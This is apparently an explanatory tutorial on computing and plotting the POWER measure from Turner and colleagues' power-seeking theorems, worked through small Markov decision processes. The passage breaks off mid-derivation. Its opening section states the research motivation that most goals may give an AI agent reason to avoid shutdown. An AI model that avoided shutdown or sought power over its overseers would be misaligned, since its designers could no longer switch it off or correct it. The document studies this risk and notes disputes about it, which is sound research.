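# Computing and plotting POWER in small Markov decision processes

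## What POWER measures and how to read a plot of it

POWER measures how good an agent's position is before its goal is known. The POWER of a state in a decision problem is the average reward per step that an optimal agent would collect after starting there, if its goal were drawn at random. The formal quantity is modeled on the ordinary idea of power, and the capitals distinguish the two. On what philosophers call the dispositional view, power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. For example, money gives a person power and physical restraint takes it away, largely regardless of what that person wants.

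POWER grew out of research on side effects. Alexander Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, had built agents that were penalized for changing their own ability to achieve a set of randomly generated goals. The penalty also kept them from doing damage that nobody had told them to avoid, such as irreversibly pushing a box into a corner. Turner said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that he had no idea, formally, why random goals were related to the damage people care about. He said he began working through tiny decision problems to find out.

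In the preprint *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked whether most goals favour keeping options open. In the finished paper, presented under the same title at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved that they do whenever an environment has certain symmetries. The question was motivated by the worry that if nearly every goal gives an AI agent a reason to avoid shutdown, its designers cannot count on switching it off when it misbehaves. Researchers still dispute how far the theorems support that worry. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that they do not establish a claim strong enough to support the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI. This objection concerns what can be inferred from the theorems and does not affect how POWER is calculated.

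### A world with four states

One example world has four states, named start, candy, chocolate and hug. From start, the agent has three actions, one leading to each of the other states. Those three are terminal, so an agent that enters one can never leave.

A description of this kind is called a Markov decision process (MDP). It specifies a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Here every probability is 0 or 1, but an action could also lead to candy with probability 2/3 and to hug with probability 1/3. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. In this world, the only choice is where to go from start.

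The agent's goal enters as a reward function, which gives each state a number that the agent collects at every step it spends there. The discount rate, written γ (gamma) and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards: each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects a total of

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The agent is myopic when γ is near 0, because almost nothing after the next step counts, and farsighted when γ is near 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that discounting also keeps the total reward finite in a process that never ends, as long as rewards are bounded and γ is below 1.

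Suppose start has reward 0.3, candy 0.9, chocolate 0.4 and hug 0.6, and γ is 1/2. Every route begins with the 0.3. Going to candy adds 0.9 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …), which is 0.9, for a total of 1.2. The total is 0.9 for going to hug and 0.7 for going to chocolate. A state's optimal value under a reward function, written V*, is the largest total that can be reached from that state. V* of start is therefore 1.2, and the optimal policy is to go to candy.

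### The best of n random draws

We now draw the reward function at random instead of using that one. From here on, we by default draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent sees the rewards and heads for the terminal state with the highest one. Its average performance depends on the expected value of the largest of the three terminal rewards.

With n draws, the chance that all of them fall below some level x is xⁿ, so the chance that the largest exceeds x is 1 − xⁿ. Integrating that chance over x from 0 to 1 gives the average of the largest draw:

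1 − 1/(n+1) = n/(n+1)

One draw averages 1/2, the best of two averages 2/3, and the best of three averages 3/4. So an agent at start averages 3/4 per step once it has moved. An agent already at candy has no choice left, so it gets candy's reward, which averages 1/2. Each additional option adds less to the average, with the second adding 1/6 and the eleventh adding 1/132.

The agent learns its reward function before it acts, and all of start's advantage comes from this order. If the agent had to commit to a terminal state before the draw, it would expect 1/2 per step from start, the same as everywhere else, because each terminal state gives an average reward of 1/2. Only the person calculating POWER is uncertain about the reward function.

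### The definition

Turner and colleagues define POWER as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E stands for the average over random reward functions. Without the subtraction and the factor in front, this would simply be the average optimal value, which is a poor measure for two reasons.

V* includes the reward of the state the agent is already in. The agent collects this reward whatever it does next, so the reward doesn't reflect the agent's control over the future, and the formula subtracts it.

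The other problem is that average optimal value grows with the sum of the discounts, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which increases without limit as γ approaches 1. In the four-state world, the average optimal value of start is 1.25 at γ = 0.5, 74.75 at 0.99 and 749.75 at 0.999. For candy, the figures are 1, 50 and 500. The agent has the same choices at every γ, and the values grow only because future rewards count for more. Without the current step, the discounts add up to γ/(1−γ), so the definition multiplies by the reciprocal, (1−γ)/γ, to cancel this growth.

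Multiplying V* − R by (1−γ)/γ gives a weighted average of future reward per step. The reward k steps ahead has weight (1−γ)γ^(k−1), and the weights sum to 1. For start, the average of V* − R is 3/4 × γ/(1−γ), so POWER is 3/4 at every discount rate. For candy, it is 1/2 at every discount rate.

Under uniform independent rewards, POWER in an environment with N states lies between 1/2 and N/(N+1). The lower bound holds because any fixed policy averages 1/2 and the optimal policy does at least as well. Turner and colleagues proved the upper bound, which is the average of the highest reward in the environment. A state reaches this bound if the agent can move from it to any state, including itself, in one step with certainty and then stay in the state it chose. In a four-state environment, the range is 1/2 to 4/5. Even a dead end has POWER of at least 1/2, although a reader might expect zero.

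These limits depend on both the reward distribution and the environment. If every draw assigned a reward of 1 to candy and 0 to every other state, candy and start would have POWER 1 and chocolate would have POWER 0. Whether one state has more POWER than another therefore always depends on a reward distribution, even when it isn't stated.

### Discount rates as horizons

Under these weights, the rewards that make up POWER arrive after an average of 1/(1−γ) steps, which is the agent's typical horizon. For a discount rate of 0.99, that is 100 steps.

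The same figure follows if γ is read as the probability, at each step, that the episode continues, as *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) does. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that a process that ends with probability 1−γ at every step is still running at step k with probability γᵏ. This is also the discount on a reward k steps away. The process lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average.

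| Discount rate γ | Typical horizon, in steps | Weight on the next step | Weight on the next ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 1 | 99% | practically all |
| 2/3 | 3 | 33% | 98% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1% | 10% |

The horizon is an average and not a cutoff. At γ = 0.99, about 37% of the weight lies more than 100 steps ahead.

The meaning of γ also depends on how long a step is. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of an industrial process with one step per hour and a 70% chance of lasting twenty years. This requires a γ of about 0.999998, or a horizon of about 56 years. In a small maze, which the agent might cross in ten moves, a γ of 0.99 already makes the agent very farsighted.

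### Seeking POWER and being optimal

POWER belongs to states, but the original question was about actions. Two definitions make the link, and people easily run them together.

An action is power-seeking compared with an alternative if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. An action's optimality probability is the share of random reward functions for which that action is optimal. In the four-state world, all three actions lead to states with POWER 1/2, so none is power-seeking compared with the others, and each has an optimality probability of 1/3.

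Adding a fourth action at start, which is to stay there, shows that a power-seeking action need not be optimal for most reward functions. The agent can now settle in any of the four states, and the POWER of start rises from 3/4 to 4/5. Staying leads back to a state with POWER 4/5, while every other action leads to a state with POWER 1/2, so staying is the power-seeking choice. But staying is optimal only when start has the highest of the four rewards. This is true of one reward function in four, the same share as for each of the other actions. For the other three in four, the agent does best to use its options by leaving at once.

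POWER depends on the size of the best achievable reward under each reward function, while optimality probability depends only on which action is best, however small the margin. POWER after an action also excludes the reward for the state the action leads to, although that reward may be the whole reason for taking it. On AXRP, Turner gave an informal example in which the choice that gives more power is optimal for almost no goals. A traveller can teleport to every place on Earth except one, and could take an extra step to upgrade the teleporter to reach the last place too. The upgrade adds a little power, but for nearly every destination the best plan is to skip it and go directly.

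### Two kinds of plot

A plot for a small environment usually has γ on the horizontal axis, POWER on the vertical axis, and one curve for each state. The formula is undefined at γ = 0 and γ = 1, but Turner and colleagues proved that POWER extends continuously to both values, so the curves have well-defined endpoints.

At the left end of the curve, POWER depends only on the reward at the next step. If actions are deterministic and the agent can reach n different states in one step, the curve starts at n/(n+1). At the right end, early rewards no longer matter, and the height depends on the long-run average reward the agent can achieve.

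In the original four-state world, the curves for start and candy are flat lines at 3/4 and 1/2, because the first move determines everything that follows. A curve bends when the options available to the agent soon are better or worse than those available later. POWER can fall as γ rises, even though average optimal value never does when rewards are non-negative. This is because POWER is an average per step, so giving more weight to later steps lowers it if the agent can do less with them. One of the curves in the 2021 paper's example falls for this reason. Where two curves cross, the ranking of the two states flips, which also changes which of two actions leading to them is power-seeking.

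The curves can be exact for small environments. In larger ones, a program estimates each point by sampling many reward functions, solving the problem for each, and averaging the results.

A heat map suits environments with a spatial layout, such as a grid or a maze. It colours each cell by the POWER of an agent standing there at one fixed value of γ, which is equivalent to reading every state's curve at that γ. A single map can't show how POWER changes with γ, so heat maps usually come in sets, with one for a low γ (myopic) beside one for a high γ (farsighted).

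The colour scale on a map often runs from that map's lowest value to its highest, so the same yellow can stand for different numbers on neighbouring maps, and small differences can look large. Turner and colleagues proved that if two states can each reach the other with certainty in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1−γ. On a grid where the agent can always step back, adjacent cells at γ = 0.99 therefore differ by at most 0.01, and cells five steps apart by at most 0.05. A bright peak may be only a few hundredths higher than the dark cells around it, so the numbers printed in the cells are a better guide than the colours.

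## Candy now or wait: an exact calculation by hand

In the four-state world every curve was flat, because the first move determined the agent's final state. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner and Riggs (2019) added one state, which makes POWER depend on the discount rate. From start, the agent can now take the candy, which is still terminal, or move to a state called wait. From wait it must go on to chocolate or a hug, both terminal.

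The wait state has its own reward, drawn between 0 and 1 like all the others, though its name makes this easy to miss. The agent collects that reward once, as it passes through, but collects a terminal state's reward at every step from arrival onwards. One commenter on the post, ESRogs, first assumed that waiting gave no reward and that each treat gave its reward only once.

### One number for each plan

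Let C be candy's reward and W the reward of wait. Let M be the higher of the rewards of chocolate and hug. An agent that reaches wait will move to whichever of the two pays more, so it gets M from then on. The reward of start comes first whatever the agent does, so it drops out of the comparison. The rest adds up to:

- candy: γC + γ²C + γ³C + … = γC/(1−γ)
- waiting: γW + γ²M + γ³M + … = γW + γ²M/(1−γ)

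Multiplying both by (1−γ)/γ, the factor in the definition of POWER, turns these totals into averages per step. Candy is worth C, and waiting is worth

Y = (1−γ)W + γM

The agent should wait when Y is larger than C. Suppose candy has reward 0.6, wait 0.3, chocolate 0.9 and hug 0.2. Then M is 0.9 and Y is 0.3 + 0.6γ. At γ = 0.2, waiting is worth 0.42, so the agent takes the candy. At γ = 0.8, waiting is worth 0.78, so the agent waits. The two plans are equally good at γ = 0.5.

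### How often waiting is optimal

C is uniform between 0 and 1, so the chance that it falls below any given number y is y itself. The chance that C falls below Y is therefore the average of Y. This saves a good deal of integration. W averages 1/2, and M, as the best of two draws, averages 2/3. The optimality probability of waiting is

(1−γ) × 1/2 + γ × 2/3 = (3+γ)/6

Candy gets the remaining (3−γ)/6. Chocolate and hug are interchangeable, so the agent ends up at each for half of waiting's share, or (3+γ)/12. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), an early preprint on the same theory, gives the same formulas.

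On a plot, each of the two first moves gives a straight line that starts at 1/2. The line for waiting rises to 2/3, and the line for candy falls to 1/3.

The right-hand ends of the lines can be found without algebra. When γ is close to 1, nearly all the reward comes from the terminal state where the agent ends up. Each of the three terminal states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and two of them are reached by choosing wait. Turner and Riggs count in the same way for a position in tic-tac-toe, with random rewards on the final boards instead of a prize for winning. One move keeps the game going and leaves five final boards within reach, while every other move ends the game at once. A farsighted agent keeps the game going for half of all reward functions and makes each game-ending move for a tenth of them.

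The reward for passing through wait matters when γ is near zero. If waiting gave no reward, the agent would compare C with γM, and waiting would be optimal with probability 2γ/3. That probability starts at zero and reaches 1/2 only at γ = 3/4. A nearly myopic agent would almost never wait, only because waiting would mean giving up one step's reward.

### Which reward functions change the agent's choice

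The rise from 1/2 to 2/3 is a net figure. As γ grows, the agent switches from candy to waiting under some reward functions and from waiting to candy under fewer others. Whether it switches, and in which direction, depends on where C falls relative to W and M.

| Order of the rewards | Share of reward functions | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| C below both W and M | 5/12 | waits at every γ |
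| C above both W and M | 1/4 | takes candy at every γ |
| C above W, below M | 1/4 | takes candy at low γ, waits at high γ |
| C below W, above M | 1/12 | waits at low γ, takes candy at high γ |

The shares come from ranking four independent draws. C is the highest with probability 1/4. For the last row, W must be the highest and C the second highest, which has probability 1/4 × 1/3. The other two rows follow because W exceeds C with probability 1/2 and M exceeds C with probability 2/3.

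For two thirds of reward functions, the best first move is the same at every discount rate. The remaining third switch once, at γ = (C−W)/(M−W). As γ rises, a quarter of all reward functions switch towards waiting and a twelfth switch away from it, so the share for which waiting is optimal grows by 1/6 in total. More switch towards waiting because M is the better of two draws, while W is a single draw. If there were only one treat behind wait, the two kinds of switch would be equally common, and waiting would be optimal half of the time at every γ.

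In larger environments, the agent can change its choice back and forth as γ rises. Turner and colleagues proved in the preprint that, for a given reward function, the order of any two plans can switch at most 2N−2 times in an environment with N states. That bound is eight here, but only one switch can happen because C stays fixed while Y changes linearly from W to M.

### POWER at each state

Candy, chocolate and hug keep their POWER of 1/2. At wait, the agent picks the better of two terminal states and stays there, so wait's POWER is 2/3 at every γ.

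Start takes more work, because its POWER is the average of the larger of C and Y. Fix Y at some value y first. With probability y, candy is worth less than that, and the agent waits and gets y. This contributes y². Otherwise the agent takes the candy, with C somewhere between y and 1, which contributes the integral of c from y to 1, or (1−y²)/2. The sum is

y² + (1−y²)/2 = (1+y²)/2

What remains is the average of Y². The average of W² is 1/3 and the average of M² is 1/2. W and M are independent, so their product averages 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Hence

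average of Y² = (1−γ)²/3 + 2γ(1−γ)/3 + γ²/2 = 1/3 + γ²/6

and substituting this gives

POWER(start, γ) = 2/3 + γ²/12

The values at γ = 0 and γ = 1 in the following table are limits.

| γ | POWER of start | POWER of wait | POWER of candy | Optimality probability of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 (0.667) | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 (0.500) |
| 0.5 | 11/16 (0.688) | 2/3 | 1/2 | 7/12 (0.583) |
| 1 | 3/4 (0.750) | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 (0.667) |

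A plot of POWER against γ shows two horizontal lines and one curve. Candy, chocolate and hug share the lower line, and wait has the upper one. The curve for start begins on the upper line at γ = 0 and curves slowly upward. By γ = 0.5, it has completed only a quarter of its total increase, while the optimality probability of waiting has completed half of its increase.

The endpoints follow from the n/(n+1) rule, with two states in reach at the next step and three terminal states in the long run.

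The slow start occurs because moving the first bit of weight from W to M gains nothing on average. Raising γ moves this weight only when the agent waits. At γ near 0, the agent waits only when W is higher than C, and in those cases W averages 2/3, the same as M. At larger γ, the agent waits more selectively, increasingly because M is high, so moving weight to M produces an average gain.

The preprint includes a proof that POWER can't exceed what an agent would earn if, at each step, it could occupy the best state reachable in exactly that many steps. From start, two states are reachable in one step, and three in any larger number of steps. The upper bound is therefore (1−γ) × 2/3 + γ × 3/4, or 2/3 + γ/12, which is a straight line with the same endpoints as the POWER curve. The curve is below this line between the endpoints, by at most 1/48, because the agent sometimes can't have both the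 best state at the first step and the best state afterward. For example, if W is the highest reward and C the second highest, the agent would like to collect W and then return for the candy. If M is highest and W lowest, it would like candy for one step and then the better treat.

This calculation stays short because there are only three complete plans to compare. A larger environment needs a systematic way to list them.

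### Waiting at a discount rate of zero

Waiting leads to POWER 2/3 and taking the candy leads to POWER 1/2, so waiting is power-seeking compared with candy at every discount rate. Yet when γ is 0, each choice is optimal for half of reward functions.

The two results are consistent because they count time from different states. The POWER of wait is calculated for an agent already there. If that agent is myopic, it cares only about its next step, which is a choice between chocolate and a hug. For an agent still at start, that choice is two steps ahead, so at γ = 0 it doesn't affect the agent's decision. The extra options exist at every γ, but an agent at start has a reason to pursue them only if it cares about what happens after the next step.

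So a myopic agent has no general tendency to wait, and the tendency appears gradually as γ rises. At γ = 0.01, waiting is optimal with probability 0.502. Later rewards can overturn the agent's immediate preference only if C and W lie within 0.01 of each other. About 2% of reward functions meet this condition, and even among those, later rewards often don't change the preference.

In this game, the action that seeks POWER is always optimal at least as often as the alternative. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2019) gives an example about trade school and college where the POWER-seeking action is optimal less often.

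How far these results apply to trained AI systems is a separate question. In 2023 Turner added a note to the waiting-game post, saying that its narrow technical claims are correct but that it is "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it misrepresents the role of reward functions in reinforcement learning, the method of training agents by reward.

### Rewards of only 0 or 1

The straight lines for optimality probability depend on the uniform distribution. Suppose instead that a fair coin sets each state's reward to 0 or 1. In the preprint, Turner and colleagues give the direct option, candy here, a share of 10/24 and each of the two delayed options 7/24. These shares are the same at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. Waiting therefore gets 14/24, or 7/12. The uniform distribution gives waiting that share only at γ = 1/2.

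Going through the cases explains the figures. Start's own reward doesn't matter, so there are 16 equally likely reward functions:

- Candy pays 0 in eight of them. Waiting is then strictly better unless wait, chocolate and hug all pay 0 too. That makes seven wins for waiting and one tie.
- Candy pays 1 in the other eight. No plan can beat 1 per step, and waiting can match it only if wait pays 1 and at least one of the two treats does as well. That makes three ties and five wins for candy.

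None of this depends on γ, because a reward function makes the agent switch only if C lies strictly between W and M, which is impossible with just two possible rewards. For example, suppose candy and chocolate have reward 1 while wait and hug have reward 0. Even at γ = 0.999 the agent takes the candy, because it would lose one step's reward by going to chocolate and gain nothing afterwards. With uniform rewards, candy and chocolate would almost never have exactly the same reward, and a sufficiently farsighted agent would go for the better one.

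Four of the 16 reward functions leave candy and waiting tied, so the shares also depend on how the ties count. To get the preprint's numbers, divide each tie evenly among the tied plans, treating "wait, then chocolate" and "wait, then hug" as separate plans. When every reward is 0 or every reward is 1, all three plans tie and candy gets a third. In the other two ties, candy ties with one plan and gets a half. Its total is 5 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 6⅔ out of 16, which is 10/24. Other rules give other totals:

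| How ties count | Candy | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5/16 | 7/16 |
| Half to each first move | 7/16 | 9/16 |
| Evenly among the tied plans | 10/24 | 14/24 |
| In full for every tied move | 9/16 | 11/16 |

Waiting leads under every rule, but by different amounts, and the shares in the last row add up to more than 1. With uniform rewards, all four rules agree. A tie would require C to equal Y exactly, and Turner and colleagues proved that such ties have probability zero for any continuous reward distribution.

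Ties also change what happens near γ = 0. At exactly 0, the agent compares one coin with another, and candy and wait tie in eight of the 16 cases. At any γ above 0, the later rewards break four of those ties, three in favor of waiting and one in favor of candy. Waiting therefore takes the lead as soon as γ exceeds 0, and its lead then stays the same size. This is an exception to one of the preprint's theorems, which states that with deterministic moves and independent, continuous rewards, one option can be optimal more often than another only in environments where some plan's share changes with γ. With coin-flip rewards, waiting keeps a lead although no share changes between 0 and 1.

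The POWER of start still rises with γ. If candy gives a reward of 1, the agent gets 1 per step. If candy gives 0, the agent gets Y, which now averages (1−γ)/2 + 3γ/4. The POWER of start is therefore 3/4 + γ/8, which rises from 3/4 to 7/8, while wait stays at 3/4 and candy at 1/2. Tied plans have equal value, so the rule for ties doesn't affect these results. If only chocolate gives a reward, the agent waits at every γ above 0 and averages γ per step, so its average reward rises with γ even though its first move stays the same.

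## Listing every useful path: exact POWER in the 2021 paper's example

We can calculate POWER exactly in environments larger than the waiting game because the infinitely many reward functions share a finite list of best plans. The running example in the 2021 paper by Turner and colleagues requires a general method but is small enough to work out by hand.

The agent starts at a state marked with a star. From there, it can move to a terminal state, or go left or right. Going left takes it through an entrance state to a pair of states, lower left and upper left. Going right takes it through another entrance state to lower right and upper right. The agent can move back and forth within each pair. It can also stay indefinitely at any of these four states except upper left, where its only move is back to lower left. The two pairs are otherwise the same.

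### From policies to visits

A deterministic policy picks one action in each state, so a finite environment has a finite number of deterministic policies. We don't need to list policies that randomise, because every reward function has at least one deterministic optimal policy. Two actions with the same effect count as one.

For an agent starting at lower right, only the choices at lower right and upper right matter. It can stay or switch at each, which makes four policies. The two policies that stay at lower right produce the same path, because the agent never reaches upper right. That leaves three paths: staying at lower right, switching once and then staying, and alternating forever.

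A visit distribution describes a route by its discounted visits to each state, with a visit after k steps counting as γᵏ. If a route passes through s₀ and s₁ and then remains at s₂, it makes 1 visit to s₀, γ visits to s₁ and γ²/(1−γ) visits to s₂. For the three routes from lower right, at γ = 1/2, the visits are:

| Route | Visits to lower right | Visits to upper right |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 2 | 0 |
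| Switch once, then stay | 1 | 1 |
| Alternate | 4/3 | 2/3 |

Each row adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 2 here. A route's value under a reward function is the sum over all states of visits times reward, written f·r, where f is the list of visits and r is the list of rewards. Two policies with the same visits therefore have the same value under every reward function, so only one of them needs to stay on the list.

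When moves are deterministic, a program can find the routes without going through every policy. Turner and colleagues showed in their early preprint that every route consists of a stretch in which no state repeats, followed by a loop, so the program can list the routes directly.

### Routes that are never the single best

Alternating at lower right can also be eliminated. If lower right has reward 1 and upper right has reward 0, the three routes in the table are worth 2, 1 and 4/3. With the rewards swapped, they are worth 0, 1 and 2/3. Alternating comes second both times, but neither of the other routes beats it in both cases, so comparing the routes two at a time would not eliminate it.

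The table shows why it can never be the single best. Its visits are a weighted average of the other two rows, one third of "stay" plus two thirds of "switch once, then stay". Its value is the same weighted average of their values, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. At other discount rates the weights are γ/(1+γ) and 1/(1+γ), and the argument is the same. A visit distribution like this one, which is not the single best under any reward function, is called dominated.

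The word "single" matters in that definition. Turner and colleagues contrast their definition with a looser one from earlier work by Regan and Boutilier, which keeps any visit distribution that is optimal for at least one reward function. A reward function that gives every state the same reward makes all routes optimal, so the looser definition would remove nothing here.

In a larger environment, a program can test each route by searching for a reward function under which that route beats all the others. This is a linear programming problem, which standard algorithms can solve quickly. The program needs to run the test at only one discount rate γ, because Turner and colleagues proved that a reward function at one γ can be turned into another with the same optimal policies at any other γ. One way is to choose the new rewards so that every state keeps its optimal value. The best move from a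 state depends only on the values of the possible next states, so the best moves don't change either. Rescaling then brings the new rewards back between 0 and 1.

In the left-hand pair, by contrast, neither route is dominated, because dominance depends on which other routes the agent could take. From lower left, the agent can stay or alternate, but it can't switch once and then stay. Alternating is therefore the only way to collect upper left's reward repeatedly.

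### Dividing up the reward functions

With N states, a reward function is a list of N numbers between 0 and 1, which is a point in an N-dimensional cube. The next step is to find, for each surviving route, the part of the cube where that route is best.

Route i is worth at least as much as route j when

(fᵢ − fⱼ)·r ≥ 0

At a fixed γ the visits are fixed numbers, so this is a linear inequality in the rewards, and the boundary between the two routes is flat. The region where route i is best is the part of the cube that lies on route i's side of its boundary with every other route. The cube's walls are also flat, so this region is a polytope, the generalization of a polygon to any number of dimensions. Every surviving route has a polytope with positive volume. Together the polytopes fill the cube, and they overlap only at their boundaries, where routes tie. As in the waiting game, such ties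 have probability zero.

For an agent starting at s, route i contributes

((1−γ)/γ) × the integral of (fᵢ·r − R(s)) over its polytope

and POWER is the sum of these contributions.

The integrand is linear in the rewards, so its average over a polytope equals its value at the polytope's centre of mass. Each route therefore contributes the volume of its polytope times the route's reward per step at that centre. With uniform independent rewards, the volume is the share of reward functions for which the route is optimal. POWER is then the sum, over all surviving routes, of that share times the route's average reward per step when it is optimal.

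### The three published values

The dead end is terminal, so its POWER is 1/2, like that of candy.

From lower right, only two rewards affect the choice, so the cube reduces to a square. The diagonal, where the two rewards are equal, cuts it into two triangles, each with area 1/2. At the centre of mass of either triangle, the higher reward is 2/3 and the lower is 1/3. Staying is best in one triangle and pays 2/3 there. Switching once is best in the other and also pays 2/3. The sum is

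1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3

at every discount rate.

For lower left, let A be its own reward and B the reward of upper left. Staying pays A per step. Alternating collects B at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, and A at the steps between, for an average of

(1−γ)(B + γA + γ²B + γ³A + …) = (B + γA)/(1+γ)

This is larger than A exactly when B is larger than A, so the same diagonal divides the square. Staying contributes 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. In the other triangle B averages 2/3 and A averages 1/3, so alternating contributes 1/2 × (2/3 + γ/3)/(1+γ). Adding the two gives

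POWER(lower left, γ) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ)

Turner and colleagues give the same three results in the 2021 paper. At every γ strictly between 0 and 1, lower right has the most POWER of the three states and the dead end has the least.

### The star, for a farsighted agent

POWER at the star is harder to compute but still manageable as γ approaches 1, because only the loop the agent ends up in matters in that limit. Depending on the reward function, any of five loops can be the single best. The agent can stay at the dead end or at the lower right, upper right or lower left state, or it can alternate between states on the left.

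Staying at lower left is best when its reward is the highest of the five, which has probability 1/5, and the highest of five draws averages 5/6. Alternating is best when B exceeds A and their mean exceeds the rewards of the dead end and the two right-hand states. Three independent draws all fall below x with probability x³, so the probability that alternating is best is half the average of ((A+B)/2)³, or 3/32. The three remaining loops are interchangeable, so each is best with one third of the remaining probability.

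| Where the agent ends up | Share of reward functions | Average reward when best | Contribution to POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 0.235 | 0.816 | 0.192 |
| Lower right | 0.235 | 0.816 | 0.192 |
| Upper right | 0.235 | 0.816 | 0.192 |
| Lower left | 0.200 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| Alternating on the left | 0.094 | 0.689 | 0.065 |

The contributions add up to 517/640, or about 0.808. If the agent couldn't alternate on the left, it would get the best of four draws, which averages 0.8. Alternating therefore raises POWER by less than 0.01, although it is the best option for about 9% of reward functions. In most of those cases, another loop would have been nearly as good.

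The same table gives the optimality probabilities of the first move: about 47% for going right, 29% for going left and 24% for the dead end. This agrees with a theorem of Turner and colleagues that more reward functions favour going right than going left, because the right-hand part contains a copy of the left-hand part and an extra option.

### How the work grows

The number of policies grows explosively with the number of states. Suppose the agent can get from any state to any other in one step and can also stay where it is. With N states there are Nᴺ policies. Counting the routes from one starting state, and the routes that survive the test for domination, gives:

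| States | Policies | Distinct routes | Routes not dominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 27 | 11 | 3 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 261 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 8,877,691 | 10 |

The first row is the lower-right state again. In every row, the only routes worth keeping go straight to one state and stay there, so the final calculation is trivial. Most of the computation comes before that step, at least for a program that lists every route before discarding any.

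In some environments, no route can be discarded. For example, suppose a start state is followed by twenty layers of two states each, where both states in a layer lead to both states in the next and the last two are terminal. The agent has 2²⁰ possible routes, slightly over a million. None is dominated, because a reward function that assigns 1 to the states on one route and 0 to all other states makes that route the only optimal one. Although there are only 41 states, the exact method would have to compute the volumes of over a million polytopes in 40 dimensions. No known algorithm computes a polytope's exact volume from its inequalities in time polynomial in the number of dimensions.

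Logan Smith, the second author of the 2021 paper, published code online for exact calculations in Mathematica, a system for symbolic mathematics. The code handles only small deterministic MDPs with uniform rewards. These restrictions simplify the calculation, because each policy follows a fixed route and probabilities can be computed as volumes. The method would also work with random moves, if f counted expected visits, and with other reward distributions, if the integral weighted each reward function by its density.

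### Shortcuts

Sometimes the structure of an environment makes it unnecessary to list the routes. Two states with the same successors have the same POWER, because POWER leaves out the current state's reward and both states have the same possible futures. The right-hand entrance, lower right and upper right all lead to the same two states, so one calculation gives 2/3 for all three.

Two states also have equal POWER if they are symmetric, meaning that the states can be rearranged to put one in the other's place without changing the pattern of moves. In Turner and colleagues' example, the tetrahedral graph, each of the four states is linked to the other three. Any state can take the place of any other, so all four have the same POWER.

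The early preprint also contains a formula for what it calls time-uniform states. A state is time-uniform if, for every number of steps t, the states that the agent could occupy after exactly t steps either all have the same successors or are all terminal. The agent's choice at one step then never limits its choice at a later one, and at each step it can simply take the best state on offer. If there are nₜ such states after t steps, uniform rewards give

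POWER = (1−γ) × [n₁/(n₁+1) + γ·n₂/(n₂+1) + γ²·n₃/(n₃+1) + …]

In the environment with twenty layers, every nₜ is 2, so the bracket is 2/3 × 1/(1−γ). POWER is therefore 2/3 at every discount rate, and we can calculate it without using the million polytopes.

For states that aren't time-uniform, the formula gives an upper bound on POWER. In the waiting game, this bound was the straight line above the curve for start. The bound can be a poor guide to how POWER changes with γ. From lower left, for example, the agent can be in either of two states after any number of steps, so the bound is 2/3 for every γ. The true value is lower by γ/(6(1+γ)), which grows from 0 towards 1/12 as γ rises from 0 towards 1.

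### Why POWER can fall as the agent looks further ahead

That widening gap means that the POWER of lower left falls. Rewriting its formula as

1/2 + 1/(6(1+γ))

makes the fall easy to see. POWER goes from 2/3 at γ = 0 to about 0.611 at γ = 1/2 and 7/12, about 0.583, at γ = 1.

A myopic agent at lower left cares only about its next step, which it can spend in whichever of the two states has the higher reward. A farsighted agent also cares about later steps, and if upper left has the higher reward, it can be there only every other step. The diagonal of the square doesn't move as γ changes, so each route remains optimal for half of all reward functions and the agent never changes its plan. POWER falls as γ rises only because alternating yields less reward on average when the steps back at lower left carry more weight.

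The tetrahedral graph has the same limitation if the agent must move at every step. A myopic agent gets the best of three neighbours, which averages 3/4. As γ approaches 1, the best policy is to alternate between the two highest-reward states. The highest and second highest of four draws average 4/5 and 3/5, so POWER falls to 7/10. The upper bound instead rises from 3/4 to 4/5, because the agent can reach all four states after two or more steps.

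POWER can also rise first and then fall. In an example from the preprint, Turner and colleagues consider a state from which the agent has two states to choose from at the first step, three at the second, and only one from then on. The time-uniform formula gives

(1−γ)(2/3 + 3γ/4) + γ²/2 = 2/3 + γ/12 − γ²/4

The slope is 1/12 − γ/2, so POWER rises until γ = 1/6, but only from 0.667 to 0.674. It then falls, returning to 2/3 at γ = 1/3 and reaching 1/2 at γ = 1. Below γ = 1/6, raising γ mainly moves weight from the first step to the second, where the agent has one more option. Above γ = 1/6, the weight moved to the steps where the agent has no choice matters more.

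In another of the preprint's examples, the agent repeats a five-step cycle forever, with one, three, two, one and one states available in turn. As γ goes from 0 to 1, POWER rises from 1/2 to a peak of about 0.593 near γ = 0.7, then falls to 7/12, the average over one full cycle.

### Staying put rules out a fall

In all these examples, the agent passes through states where it can't stay. If it can stay in every state, POWER never falls as γ rises.

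To see why, take a reward function and an optimal route at some discount rate γ, and let γ′ be a higher rate. An agent with discount rate γ′ can follow the same route in slow motion. It makes the first move at once. At each later step it moves on with probability

p = [γ/(1−γ)] / [γ′/(1−γ′)]

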